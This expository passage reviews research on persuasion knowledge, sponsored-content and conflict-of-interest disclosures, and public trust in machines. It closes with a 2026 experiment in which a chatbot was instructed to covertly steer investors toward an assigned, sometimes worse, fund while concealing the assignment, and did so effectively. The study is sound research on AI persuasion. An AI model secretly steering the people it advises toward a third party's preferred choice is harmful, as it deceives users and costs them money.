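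Arguing against one's own interest can have the same effect. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) give the example of a politician who tells a group something that will not win its votes. Listeners assume that he is telling the truth and that the merits of the case must have outweighed his wish for office, so they see little need to examine his reasons. Opening with an unpopular admission might therefore help a politician get a weak argument accepted.

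Surprise can also make people more careful. In the two experiments in *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion*, readers examined a message more closely when its source combined traits they did not expect together. One experiment varied likeability and expertise, and the other honesty and expertise. The politician's candour is also surprising, but it reassures people, perhaps because they can easily explain it. When they cannot explain a surprise, they have more to work out.

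Priester and Petty returned to the subject in 2003, using advertisements. People again gave more thought to product information when they did not quite trust the endorser. When the arguments were good, trusted and doubted endorsers produced equally favourable opinions, but those formed after a doubted endorsement were stronger. Agreement won by a trusted spokesperson can therefore be easier to undo later, because the customer never worked out her own reasons for it.

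People who give a message little scrutiny may still recognise that it is meant to persuade them. Everybody at a campaign speech knows that the candidate wants to change minds, so reminding a trusting listener of this would not make her more careful. Learning that the candidate has just accepted a donation from the company's rival might, because it gives her a reason to doubt his honesty.

Relying on people who have been truthful before is usually a good use of limited attention. Nobody can verify everything they hear from doctors and colleagues or read in timetables, and trying to would leave no time for the claims that need checking. But honesty rules out only a reporting bias. A sincere speaker can still be badly informed, and a listener who has stopped following the arguments closely is less likely to notice. People may also carry trust over from one subject to another, as when a patient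 takes investment tips from a good surgeon.

### Computers as neutral sources

A computer seems to have even less to gain from persuading people than a candid politician does, because it has no salary, votes or feelings at stake. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term *machine heuristic* for the rule of thumb that machines are objective, accurate and free of human prejudice. People who hold this belief don't have to reason it through each time, since a sign that they are dealing with a machine can be enough to bring it to mind.

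Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the idea in 2019 with 160 people who looked for a flight using an online chat agent, presented as either a human or a machine. The agent asked for their credit card details. People who believed strongly in the machine heuristic were more willing to give their details to the machine. Those who did not hold the belief showed no such preference, so the label alone could not have produced the trust.

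In *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human* (2022), Aaron Garvey, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek found that customers took a worse-than-expected offer better from an AI than from a person, but responded more warmly to a person when the offer was better than expected. The researchers think this is because people see weaker intentions, selfish or kind, in an AI. A high price looks greedy and a low one generous when a person offers it, but less so when an AI does.

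A listener who trusts an honest politician has considered his motives and judged them good, or at least weaker than the facts, whereas a customer dealing with a machine may conclude that it has no motives to consider. In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's terms, she has ruled out a reporting bias because she thinks the machine is incapable of one. A knowledge bias remains possible, since software without motives can still repeat the errors and slants in the text it learned from.

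Chat agents that sold airline tickets in 2019 were much simpler than current assistants, which hold long conversations, remember their users and express opinions. A system that talks like a person may remind users of what they know about persuasive people or, equally, about helpful ones.

### Distrust of machines

People do not always think of machines as neutral. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. Respondents thought most of the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats often saw it too. When the researchers instructed the models to be more neutral, people saw less slant.

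This is strong evidence that people can see bias in a chatbot's answers when they look for it, but weaker evidence of what they notice in ordinary use. The researchers asked about slant, which may have prompted people to look for it. The topics were also political, and Americans have much more practice detecting the other party's views than detecting slanted advice about mattresses or pension plans.

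A reader can also think an answer is slanted without thinking it is an attempt to persuade her. She may believe that a model leans left because of the books and websites it learned from, which would be a knowledge bias that nobody intended. If she believes instead that the company chose the slant, she attributes a motive to the company and has a reason to resent the slant as well as correct for it.

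Some distrust of machines has little to do with motives. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*: people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes doubted its competence and often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better overall. In a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, labeling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate, whether it was true or false and even if a human had written it. These readers treated a machine's involvement as a reason for caution, which is the reverse of the machine heuristic.

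The same person can have both reactions. She may distrust AI-written news because she associates it with fabrication, yet ask an assistant to compare two washing machines because that seems like a matter of calculation. Her suspicion depends on the task and on the software's past errors, but neither shows whether anyone has an interest in the answer.

### Who is behind the answer

A customer who resents a clerk's flattery can blame the clerk or the shop, and both want the same sale. When software gives advice, it is less obvious who is doing the persuading, and the possible persuaders may want different things.

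Sundar and Clifford Nass studied an early version of this problem in 2000. They had people work with computers, and told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmer or with another person through the machine. The groups responded differently, and Sundar and Nass concluded that people usually treat the computer itself as the source. Mentioning the programmer should have changed nothing if people already thought of a computer as a channel for its programmer.

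That habit matters if it extends to AI assistants. Suppose Ana, wiser after her experience with Ben, asks an assistant which mattress to buy. If she takes the assistant as the agent, she may reasonably conclude that it wants nothing from her, or nothing to do with mattresses. She can still doubt its competence and check its facts, but her knowledge of sales motives will give her no reason to suspect it.

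If Ana thinks of the company that made the model, she has more motives to consider. The company wants subscribers, and perhaps wants her to keep talking. It may have political reasons to avoid some answers and commercial reasons to favour its own products. It also has good reason to be accurate, since people stop using an assistant that gives bad advice. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only about three in ten Americans said they had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. But such wariness protects Ana only if she thinks of the company while she is reading about springs and foam.

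A sponsor would be the closest match to the mattress company that paid Ben. If a manufacturer has paid for a place in the answer, Ana has good reason to discount the recommendation, and she knows how because she has come across commissions before. Anyone can see that an assistant is software, and most people can name the company that made it, but Ana can't see a sponsor unless someone tells her about it, and a notice that she is talking to an AI would not reveal the sponsor.

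Her choice of agent also determines which answers she checks. Someone worried about the model's competence should look for mistakes in any answer, even a recipe. Someone worried about its maker should be most careful with answers about that company or its rivals, and someone worried about a sponsor should focus on answers that recommend something to buy. Ana may decide, correctly, that the software gains nothing from selling her a mattress, and so never ask whether a manufacturer would.

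## Sponsored articles and posts: what a disclosure changes

Paying for a place in an AI assistant's answer would be fairly new, but companies have long paid for places in newspapers and television programmes. *Sponsored content* is material that people read or watch for its own sake, but that carries a brand or message a company has paid to include. Examples include a newspaper article commissioned by an advertiser and a sitcom in which a cereal company has paid to have its box on the family's table. Advertisers call a paid article or post *native advertising* when it copies the form of the material around it.

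Suppose Ana reads an article about back pain that a mattress company paid for on her usual news site. The headline, typeface and photographs match the site's other articles, and only a small label suggests that this one is different. Ana has learned from years of reading that the site's editors choose the stories and check the facts, so she may give the advertiser the trust that the journalists earned. She also reads the article for information, whereas she would ignore a banner ad from the same company.

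Posts by influencers, people whom companies pay to promote products to their online following, gain credibility in a similar way. *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) describes contracts that list the hashtags, terms and links an influencer must include. The post still looks like one person's opinion. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) combines 135 experiments and finds that influencers did more than brands' own posts to make people engage with a product and intend to buy it. It attributes the effect to influencers' credibility and attractiveness.

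### Labels that readers miss

In two experiments published in 2016, Wojdynski and Evans tested whether readers recognise a paid news article from its label. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, 242 people in the first experiment saw an ordinary story and a paid one that quoted an executive of an invented company. The paid story had 12 versions, combining four label wordings with three label positions. Only 17 people, or 7%, identified the paid story as advertising. Readers were seven times more likely to do so when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used terms like "brand voice" or "presented by", though a ratio based on 17 people can't be precise.

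The second experiment used eye tracking to record where on the page people looked. When the label was at the top, where US regulators recommended placing it in print, 40% of readers looked at it. That rose to 60% when the label was at the bottom and 90% when it was in the middle, where readers would come across it while following the story. Yet only 17% of participants identified the articles as advertising, so many must have looked at the label without realizing they were reading an ad.

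Disclosures may fail partly because of their wording. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) cite several studies in which people noticed the word "sponsored" but did not understand that it meant paid advertising. A reader might think a company had supported the news site, as a local firm sponsors a football team.

Most participants in these experiments did not notice the persuasion attempt, and those who did generally gave less favourable evaluations. In *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, Amazeen and Muddiman found the same difficulty with recognition. They also found that native advertising lowered opinions of both established and online news publishers, but less so for the established ones, perhaps because their reputations protected them.

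### How large the effects are

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 data sets comparing people who saw a sponsorship disclosure with people who did not. It expressed each effect as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and a positive value means the disclosure increased the measured response.

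The last column below expresses these correlations as the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the measure used earlier for warnings. The conversion assumes the groups are the same size.

| Response | Number of results | Correlation with disclosure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 50 | .255 | 0.53 |
| Understanding of persuasive intent | 63 | .257 | 0.53 |
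| Resistance | 32 | .110 | 0.22 |
| Credibility | 82 | −.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude to the brand | 89 | −.108 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | 66 | −.023 | −0.05 |

A correlation of .255 means that the average person who saw a disclosure scored higher on recognition than about 70% of those who did not. For resistance the figure is about 59%, where 50% would mean no effect. Disclosure is associated with about 6.5% of the variation in recognition and 1.2% of the variation in resistance, calculated by squaring the correlations. Eisend, Pol and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Have We Learned About Consumer Research?*, found an average correlation of .28 across 222 meta-analyses, so the effects on recognition and understanding are ordinary for the field and the others are weak. The effect on intentions was too small to distinguish from zero.

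Disclosures help people notice and understand persuasion more than they make people resist it. Some of those who noticed it probably thought the arrangement was fair, and others may not have cared, but average results don't distinguish between these groups.

### From a label to an opinion

Eisend and colleagues used a *path model*, a diagram of variables connected by arrows, to estimate how a disclosure changes opinions. The number on each arrow is the expected change in the second variable, in standard deviations, when the first rises by one standard deviation and the other variables with arrows to the second stay the same. The effect along a chain of arrows is the product of their numbers, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all the chains.

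A disclosure can directly increase understanding of persuasive intent (.182), for example by stating that a company wants to sell something. It can also help people recognise the content as advertising (.255), which helps them understand that intent (.294). The total effect on understanding is .182 + .255 × .294 = .257, about 29% of which comes through recognition.

People who recognised the content as advertising remembered the brand better (a total effect of .363), but understanding its intent had no reliable effect on memory (.054). This is probably because a label draws attention to the brand. Only disclosures that named the brand increased recall (.319, compared with −.040 for the others). A label meant to protect readers can therefore help the advertiser, and Eisend and colleagues suggest that advertisers use sponsored content for new, unknown brands.

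Recognition had almost no total effect on people's attitude to the brand (−.023, not statistically significant) because, in the model, several effects cancel out. Recognition makes people remember the brand, and people tend to like brands they remember, but it also increases understanding of intent and resistance, which lower their opinion of the brand. Understanding of intent had a clear negative effect (−.326). A little over half of this was direct, and most of the rest came from people finding the message less credible or resisting it. Ana could spot that the back-pain article was an advertisement and like the mattress as much as before, but she would probably like it less if she understood that the article was meant to make her buy one.

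The same method helps explain why disclosure has so little effect on resistance. The indirect effects through recognition and understanding add up to about .179, but the direct effect of disclosure on resistance is negative (−.069), which leaves a total of .110. Among people with equal recognition and understanding, those who saw a disclosure resisted slightly less. They may have given the source credit for being open. But small negative direct effects also arise easily in models whose variables overlap, so this is only weak evidence that openness reduces resistance.

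### Wording, timing and age

Disclosures that stated the persuasive intent had a correlation of .449 with understanding, compared with .203 for those that did not. If understanding lowers attitudes by as much as it does in the path model, this difference of .246 should make the correlation with attitude about .08 more negative. The observed correlations with attitude were −.171 and −.094, a difference of .077. However, only 11 results on attitude came from disclosures that stated the intent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

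Using the word "advertising" in a disclosure roughly doubled the disclosure's correlation with recognition of the content as an ad, from .204 to .418. It did not make the content less credible (.008), although disclosures without the word did (−.150). Publishers who choose vaguer labels to protect their credibility may therefore be mistaken, though the figure for "advertising" comes from only six results.

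People also have to notice the label. The correlation with recognition was .396 in studies where everyone was aware of the disclosure and .209 in the rest. An earlier review of 21 studies by Boerman and van Reijmersdal similarly found that few people were aware of disclosures, but that disclosures brought persuasion knowledge to mind in those who were.

The timing of a disclosure can change which effects of a product placement people correct for. *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?* (Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh, 2013) studied placements including a breakfast cereal that appeared for a few seconds in a sitcom. Viewers who had seen the cereal liked it more than viewers who had seen an invented brand, and were more than three times as likely to name it among the first three cereals that came to mind (University of Colorado Boulder, *Covert product placements in TV shows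 increase consumers’ memories and brand attitudes*, 2013).

When viewers learned about the sponsorship before the programme, the placement no longer made them more likely to name the cereal, but they still liked it more. When they learned about it afterwards, both effects disappeared. A viewer told in advance that a programme contains paid placements doesn't yet know which products to discount, and she may have forgotten the warning by the time a cereal box appears. If she is told afterwards, she can think back to the cereal and adjust her opinion.

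The meta-analysis found the same pattern for attitudes. Disclosures after the content correlated at −.348 with attitude to the brand and −.423 with credibility, compared with −.048 and −.014 for earlier disclosures. However, late disclosures increased understanding only slightly more than early ones did (.278 against .254). People may have reacted badly to late disclosures because they felt deceived. Ana's annoyance when she heard about Ben's commission a month late would fit this explanation.

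These experiments may also overstate how useful a late disclosure is. Participants usually give their opinions soon after seeing the disclosure, when they can still correct them. Ana had already bought the mattress, and someone reading news on a phone may leave before reaching a label at the end.

Disclosures had much less effect on children and adolescents than on adults. Their correlation with recognition was .300 among adults but only .019 among minors, and they lowered adults' attitudes to the brand (−.126) but not minors' (.067). Young people know less about persuasion, so a label has less knowledge to bring to mind. Each comparison included only eight to ten results for minors, and the average covers ages at which children's understanding of advertising changes greatly.

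### Why the averages are uncertain

Results in the meta-analysis vary far more than they would by chance. If the 50 results on recognition differed only by chance, the standard test of variation would give about 49, but it gave 10,020. The average of .255 therefore poorly predicts the effect of any particular label. Wording, timing and age explain some of the variation, but Eisend and colleagues tested each factor separately, and studies with clearer wording, for example, may also have had larger labels or older participants.

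Some arrows in the path model rest on very little evidence. The effect of disclosure on attitude comes from 89 results, but the link between recognition and understanding comes from four, with 689 people in total, and the link between understanding and resistance comes from three, with 423 people. The model fits the data almost perfectly, but this is weak support because a model that uses 19 arrows to reproduce 21 correlations will fit almost any data.

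The most serious problem is separating cause from correlation. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a disclosure, so they can be fairly confident that it caused the differences between the groups, but they did not assign who understood the persuasive intent. People who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to suspect its motives, and generally sceptical people may be both more likely to notice the intent and less likely to like the brand. Either would produce a negative correlation between understanding and attitude even if understanding had no effect. To test the link properly, researchers would have to change people's understanding without changing their suspicion or their view of the brand, which is hard to do.

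The meta-analysis also treats resistance as the expected result of persuasion knowledge. Its measures include scepticism and feelings of deception, but not a judgement that the tactic was fair. Eisend and colleagues acknowledge the contrary findings of *Beyond Skepticism* and ask for research on when disclosure might improve people's opinion of a brand. Studies also disagree outside research on disclosures, as Eisend and Tarrahi found in their wider meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*.

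### What happens in social media feeds

In more recent research on social media, people recognised sponsored posts much more often than Wojdynski and Evans's readers recognised sponsored articles. The ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, commissioned *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025), in which 1,900 people aged 13 to 64 looked through a simulated feed and marked each post as definitely, maybe or not an ad. On average, 54% chose "definitely" for influencers' ads and 74% for brands' own ads. Participants also mistook many ordinary posts for ads.

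The British participants knew that their task was to find ads, while Wojdynski and Evans's readers were just reading the news, so the rise from 7% to 54% doesn't show that people have become much better at spotting advertising. The ASA's researchers also found that people first look for cues in the post itself, such as a brand name or a sales pitch, and rely on the label when those cues are weak. "Paid Partnership", "Ad" and "Commission Paid" were the most consistently effective labels, while "#gifted" and "#thanks" often did no better than no label.

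Recognition may also have a stronger effect in a feed than in a laboratory, because people can scroll on. The University of Twente's *Research shows followers scroll past sponsored Instagram posts more quickly* describes an experiment in which 152 people looked at mock Instagram feeds while researchers tracked their eyes. They spent less time on sponsored posts than on ordinary ones, and their engagement fell once they noticed the advertising label or a button asking them to act. The meta-analysis, by contrast, found that disclosures slightly increased attention, if they affected it at all. Many of the studies it covered gave participants one article or programme and asked for their opinion, so they could not easily avoid the message. However, a person who scrolls past an ad may be resisting it or may just not be interested in the product.

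Many sponsored posts have no label. Ershov and colleagues examined more than 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned 268 brands, and estimated that 96% of the sponsored posts did not disclose the sponsorship. Because they had no list of undisclosed sponsored posts, they trained a program to distinguish the language of openly sponsored posts ("use code", "limited edition") from that of ordinary ones ("laugh out loud"), and then applied it to posts without a disclosure.

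This method assumes that influencers write sponsored posts in much the same way whether or not they disclose the payment, and it could misclassify an unpaid fan's enthusiastic post as advertising. A version designed to give a low estimate still put the undisclosed share at 82%. The sample contained about 773,000 disclosed posts, so the original estimate implies roughly 19 million hidden advertisements and the lower one roughly 3.5 million. The number is very uncertain, but hidden advertisements greatly outnumber disclosed ones under either estimate. In a separate survey, many people could not identify sponsored posts without a disclosure.

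Influencers still disclose sponsorships unevenly. In *Factors Influencing Sponsorship Disclosure and Attitudes Toward Problematic Digital Marketing Practices*, Ha, Ali and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 influencers in 44 countries and found that those with more than 10,000 followers were twice as likely as those with fewer to disclose sponsorships directly. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) audited about 50 TikTok videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some influencers, including ones with hundreds of thousands of followers, gave only a hashtag or a discount code and did not turn on TikTok's advertising label. Others chose the label for promoting their own business when the product was another company's. Followers who have learned to look for the official label could easily mistake such a video for an unpaid recommendation.

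## Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

An adviser can change the advice in response to a disclosure, whereas a sponsored article stays the same when a publisher labels it. This matters for doctors, brokers and anyone else with a *conflict of interest*, a personal stake that may lead them away from what is best for the person they advise. Regulators often require advisers to disclose such conflicts, assuming that clients will then discount the advice and make better decisions.

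### Jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested that assumption by having students guess the value of the coins in six jars. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Some of the 147 students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Before guessing, they read a suggestion from another student, the adviser, who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

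The jars held $18.16 on average. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator saw a note saying so. In two other groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Estimators in one of these two groups saw a note in large bold type, directly under the suggestion, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed. Estimators in the other saw no note.

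| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
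| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates, while those with a disclosed conflict went $7.10 above. Estimators made some allowance for this, but too little. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the gap between suggestions and estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, and that increase could be due to chance. Estimators earned about a fifth less than when the conflict was hidden, and advisers about a quarter more, though both differences fall just short of statistical significance. Estimators' errors also increased, and that increase is clearly significant.

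The average guess under disclosure, $18.14, was almost perfect because high and low guesses canceled out, but each person's pay depended on the accuracy of their own guess.

One flaw in the experiment is that even advisers with no reason to mislead undervalued most of the jars. Inflated advice was therefore often closer to the truth than honest advice, and estimators who sensibly discounted it became less accurate. Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoids this problem, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses near a university campus. Each adviser kept the same partner for all four houses and wrote the disclosure out by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate, but disclosure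 affected pay in much the same way as before.

### Exaggerating more, discounting too little

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why disclosure leads advisers to exaggerate. One is strategic, since an adviser who expects the estimator to subtract a few dollars can add a few dollars first. The other is *moral licensing*, which means that advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows about the conflict. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examines both mechanisms further.

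Disclosure does not always have this effect. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it could reduce bias when advisers thought of their setting as one where clients come first, and increase bias when they thought of it as one where self-interest does. The students in the coin-jar experiments had no professional norms to follow, so the results may overstate the danger of disclosure among professional advisers. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect, and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

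Clients who know about a conflict of interest still struggle to correct for it. An estimator who knows that her adviser wants a high guess doesn't know whether to subtract $2 or $10 from the number he suggests. That number also affects her own estimate, because people's estimates drift towards any number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this *anchoring*.

Cain describes an experiment with Don Moore that tested whether a warning could stop a suggested answer from influencing people. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to get them to answer too high, which disclosed the intent directly. Others read that it came from someone trying to get a low answer, that it was random,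 or that its author might have been trying to influence them one way or another. Answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. If the students read the warnings, those who were told of a motive didn't have to infer it, but they still failed to correct for it.

Real conflicts are usually less clear than this. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that experiments in which disclosure works well often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A doctor with shares in a clinic may sincerely believe it is the best one. She then has a knowledge bias but no reporting bias, so a patient who looks only for dishonesty will not find any.

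### Following advice that one distrusts

Estimators in the coin-jar experiment did not meet their advisers. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) brought advisers and the people they advised face to face and found a different problem. Their first experiment put 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh into pairs. One person in each pair chose between two lotteries, A and B, after reading the full list of prizes and the other person's recommendation. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a separate test preferred it. Most advisers could win a prize only if the chooser took B.

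When those advisers hid their interest, 42% of choosers took B, compared with 76% when they disclosed it. With more valuable prizes, the figures were 30% without disclosure and 75% with it. Choosers trusted the advice less after a disclosure and still rated A's prizes as more attractive. But they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. The disclosure "I get a prize if you choose B" is meant as a warning but sounds like a request. Sah and colleagues call this the *panhandler effect*, after the difficulty of walking past a beggar who has asked for money.

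These choosers knew what the adviser wanted and which lottery was better, but they gave in because they also wanted to avoid an unpleasant moment. Under the persuasion knowledge model, this would count as a way of coping.

The same experiment found weak evidence of moral licensing. When a chooser took B, the adviser could privately pick either lottery for himself. Of the advisers who had hidden their interest, 33% took the better lottery, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it. The advisers had no strategic reason to choose differently, since nobody was left to persuade. Perhaps those who had kept quiet were trying to convince themselves that B was a decent choice. But the difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

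Several changes weakened the pressure on choosers:

- When the experimenters disclosed the conflict in written instructions, 53% of choosers took B, compared with 75% when the adviser disclosed it.
- In another experiment, 77% took B after the adviser's own disclosure and 60% after a disclosure from the experimenters that the adviser knew about. The figure fell to 43% when the adviser didn't know that the chooser knew.
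- Of choosers who decided in front of an adviser who had disclosed, 71% took B. After the adviser left and they could reconsider, only 41% stuck with it. Among those who made their only decision in private, 42% took B.

Trust in the advice was about equally low whoever made the disclosure, so compliance seems to have dropped because choosers felt less social pressure. But deciding in private did not remove all of that pressure. Only 12% of choosers took B when they decided in private and had heard no disclosure.

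### Refusing without giving offence

Suppose Ben had told Ana about his commission before she bought the mattress. She might not have cared whether he earned it, but turning him down would have become awkward. Without the disclosure, she could have said no because of the price or because she dislikes foam. After the disclosure, Ben might take a refusal to mean that she thought he would mislead her for money. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) gives this fear of seeming distrustful its name and distinguishes it from the panhandler effect, which comes from a fear of seeming unhelpful. Insinuation anxiety should therefore matter most with advisers whom people expect to be on their side.

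They tested it on 253 ferry passengers who had agreed to fill in a survey for $5. An interviewer offered each passenger a choice between the $5 and a lottery ticket worth $4.72 on average, and he earned 50 cents whenever someone chose the lottery. Only 8% chose it when he gave no advice, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he recommended it and disclosed his bonus. A remark of similar length, that the lottery carried some risk, had no such effect (17%), so the extra conversation cannot account for the result. Choosing the lottery cost passengers only 28 cents on average, and some may have accepted that loss to avoid insulting the interviewer.

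*Insinuation Anxiety* also reports three experiments in which people imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor. When the doctor disclosed a conflict, participants worried more about appearing to think the doctor biased, but they also trusted the doctor less. These effects roughly cancelled out in one experiment, and in the other two, participants became less willing to follow the advice. Disclosure therefore does not reliably increase compliance, because the outcome depends on whether the social pressure created by this worry outweighs the loss of trust. That pressure is probably weaker when the doctor is a recording. Participants worried less and were less willing to comply when a receptionist handed them the disclosure before the appointment.

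A person listening to a recording has no history with the doctor, either. Evidence suggests that patients in long-standing relationships may find it harder to apply what they know about conflicts of interest. Cain cites a 1998 study in which many patients accepted that conflicts could affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own. Such a patient could read and understand a disclosure and still infer no motive. *Insinuation Anxiety* cites a 2011 study in which dental patients chose more expensive treatment the longer they had known their dentist. They may have been reluctant to offend, but they may also have had good reason to trust the dentist. Neither finding shows what would happen if a familiar doctor disclosed a conflict.

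### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

A disclosure can also make an adviser more convincing without pressuring anyone. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports a field study and five experiments using blog posts. The disclosures were short, clear and conspicuous, but they competed for attention with everything else in the post. Readers who saw a disclosure trusted the blogger more and thought better of the recommendation and the sponsor.

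Readers took the disclosure as a sign that the blogger was an expert, perhaps because companies seem likely to pay people who know the subject. They made this inference quickly, without asking how the payment might affect the advice, and were less likely to make it when they stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. Their favorable response to the disclosure contrasts with the average result in research on sponsored content, where disclosures slightly lowered credibility.

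### A chatbot and two index funds

People can reject a chatbot's advice without offending it or having to face it. If social pressure were the main obstacle to discounting conflicted advice, people should easily discount a chatbot with a disclosed conflict. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with 2,300 investors recruited online in April and May 2026. Another 1,400 people served as human advisers or represented a bank.

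Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six rounds and decided how much of it to invest every time. Only then did the investor see the fees of two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. If someone invests *x* units per round, then before any growth she keeps

- (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with Fund A
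- (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with Fund B.

The index multiplies both amounts equally, so it can't change which is larger. The two amounts are equal when *x* is about 66.7. Fund A is always better below that, and Fund B is always better above it. An investor putting in 40 units keeps 34.58 with A and 32.98 with B, while one putting in 100 keeps 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B.

This design is unusually informative because no taste or forecast could justify choosing the worse fund, so anyone whom the advice moved to it was worse off. In other designs, someone who follows a recommendation between equally good products may have lost nothing, and someone who buys a riskier fund may like risk. The loss from choosing the worse fund was modest, at 4.6% of the final value for the investor with 40 units and 2.2% for the one with 100. It was real money, because investors were paid the final value of their savings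 at £1 for every 400 units.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers randomly assigned it one fund to promote and instructed it to steer undecided investors subtly towards that fund and never to mention the assignment. It gave short, friendly answers and had information on both the fees and the amount invested. In a separate check without a fund to promote, the model picked the better fund 99% of the time.

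Some investors used a chatbot presented neutrally as an "AI advisor". Others learned that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. That participant earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Human advisers could earn the same bonus, and their clients also knew that a bonus was possible. No investor knew its size or which fund would trigger it.

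| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without professional experience | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The bank's disclosed interest made no detectable difference in either case. Ordinary people who could earn a commission influenced investors significantly less than the bank's chatbot did. Professionals came closer, and when they promoted the worse fund, the difference between them and the chatbots was not statistically significant. Only 200 investors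 received professional advice, so that comparison is rough.

Even investors who would have done well alone chose worse after a chatbot's advice. Among those for whom Fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did after the chatbot promoted Fund A. Many may have been relying on a simple rule that happened to give the right answer, such as picking the lower percentage fee, and abandoned it when the chatbot gave them a reason to.

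### Why the chatbot was more persuasive

The transcripts rule out some simple explanations for the chatbots' advantage. Investors sent chatbots and humans about the same number of messages, most often just one, and both kinds of adviser made clear recommendations at similar rates. Chatbots based arguments on the fees more often (in 91% of conversations, against 81% for humans) and wrote longer, more analytical messages, but none of these differences accounted for their advantage.

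Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, from 1 to 9, without telling it who had written the advice. Chatbots averaged 6.22 and humans 4.73. Among conversations with equal ratings, the chatbots' lead in persuading investors fell from 12.2 points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when the analysis also adjusted for differences in language. So the chatbots probably argued better. But GPT-5 mini was rating its own advice as well as the humans'. Although a model from another company gave similar results, such ratings cannot show what changed an investor's mind. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a machine, and may have assumed that it was better at arithmetic.

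### Noticing the bank's motive and correcting for it

Most investors with the neutral chatbot probably failed to notice a motive, since they had no warning that it was promoting anything. Investors with the bank's chatbot were warned but behaved the same way. Whether they noticed the motive and failed to correct for it is unclear, because the questionnaire covered the advice, not what they thought the bank wanted. They may have forgotten about the bank once the conversation turned to fees. They do not seem to have thought they were discounting the advice, since they rated its influence at 3.39 out of 5, the same rating as investors with the neutral chatbot gave. Clients of the ordinary human advisers, who had received a similar warning about a bonus, rated the advice's influence at 2.83.

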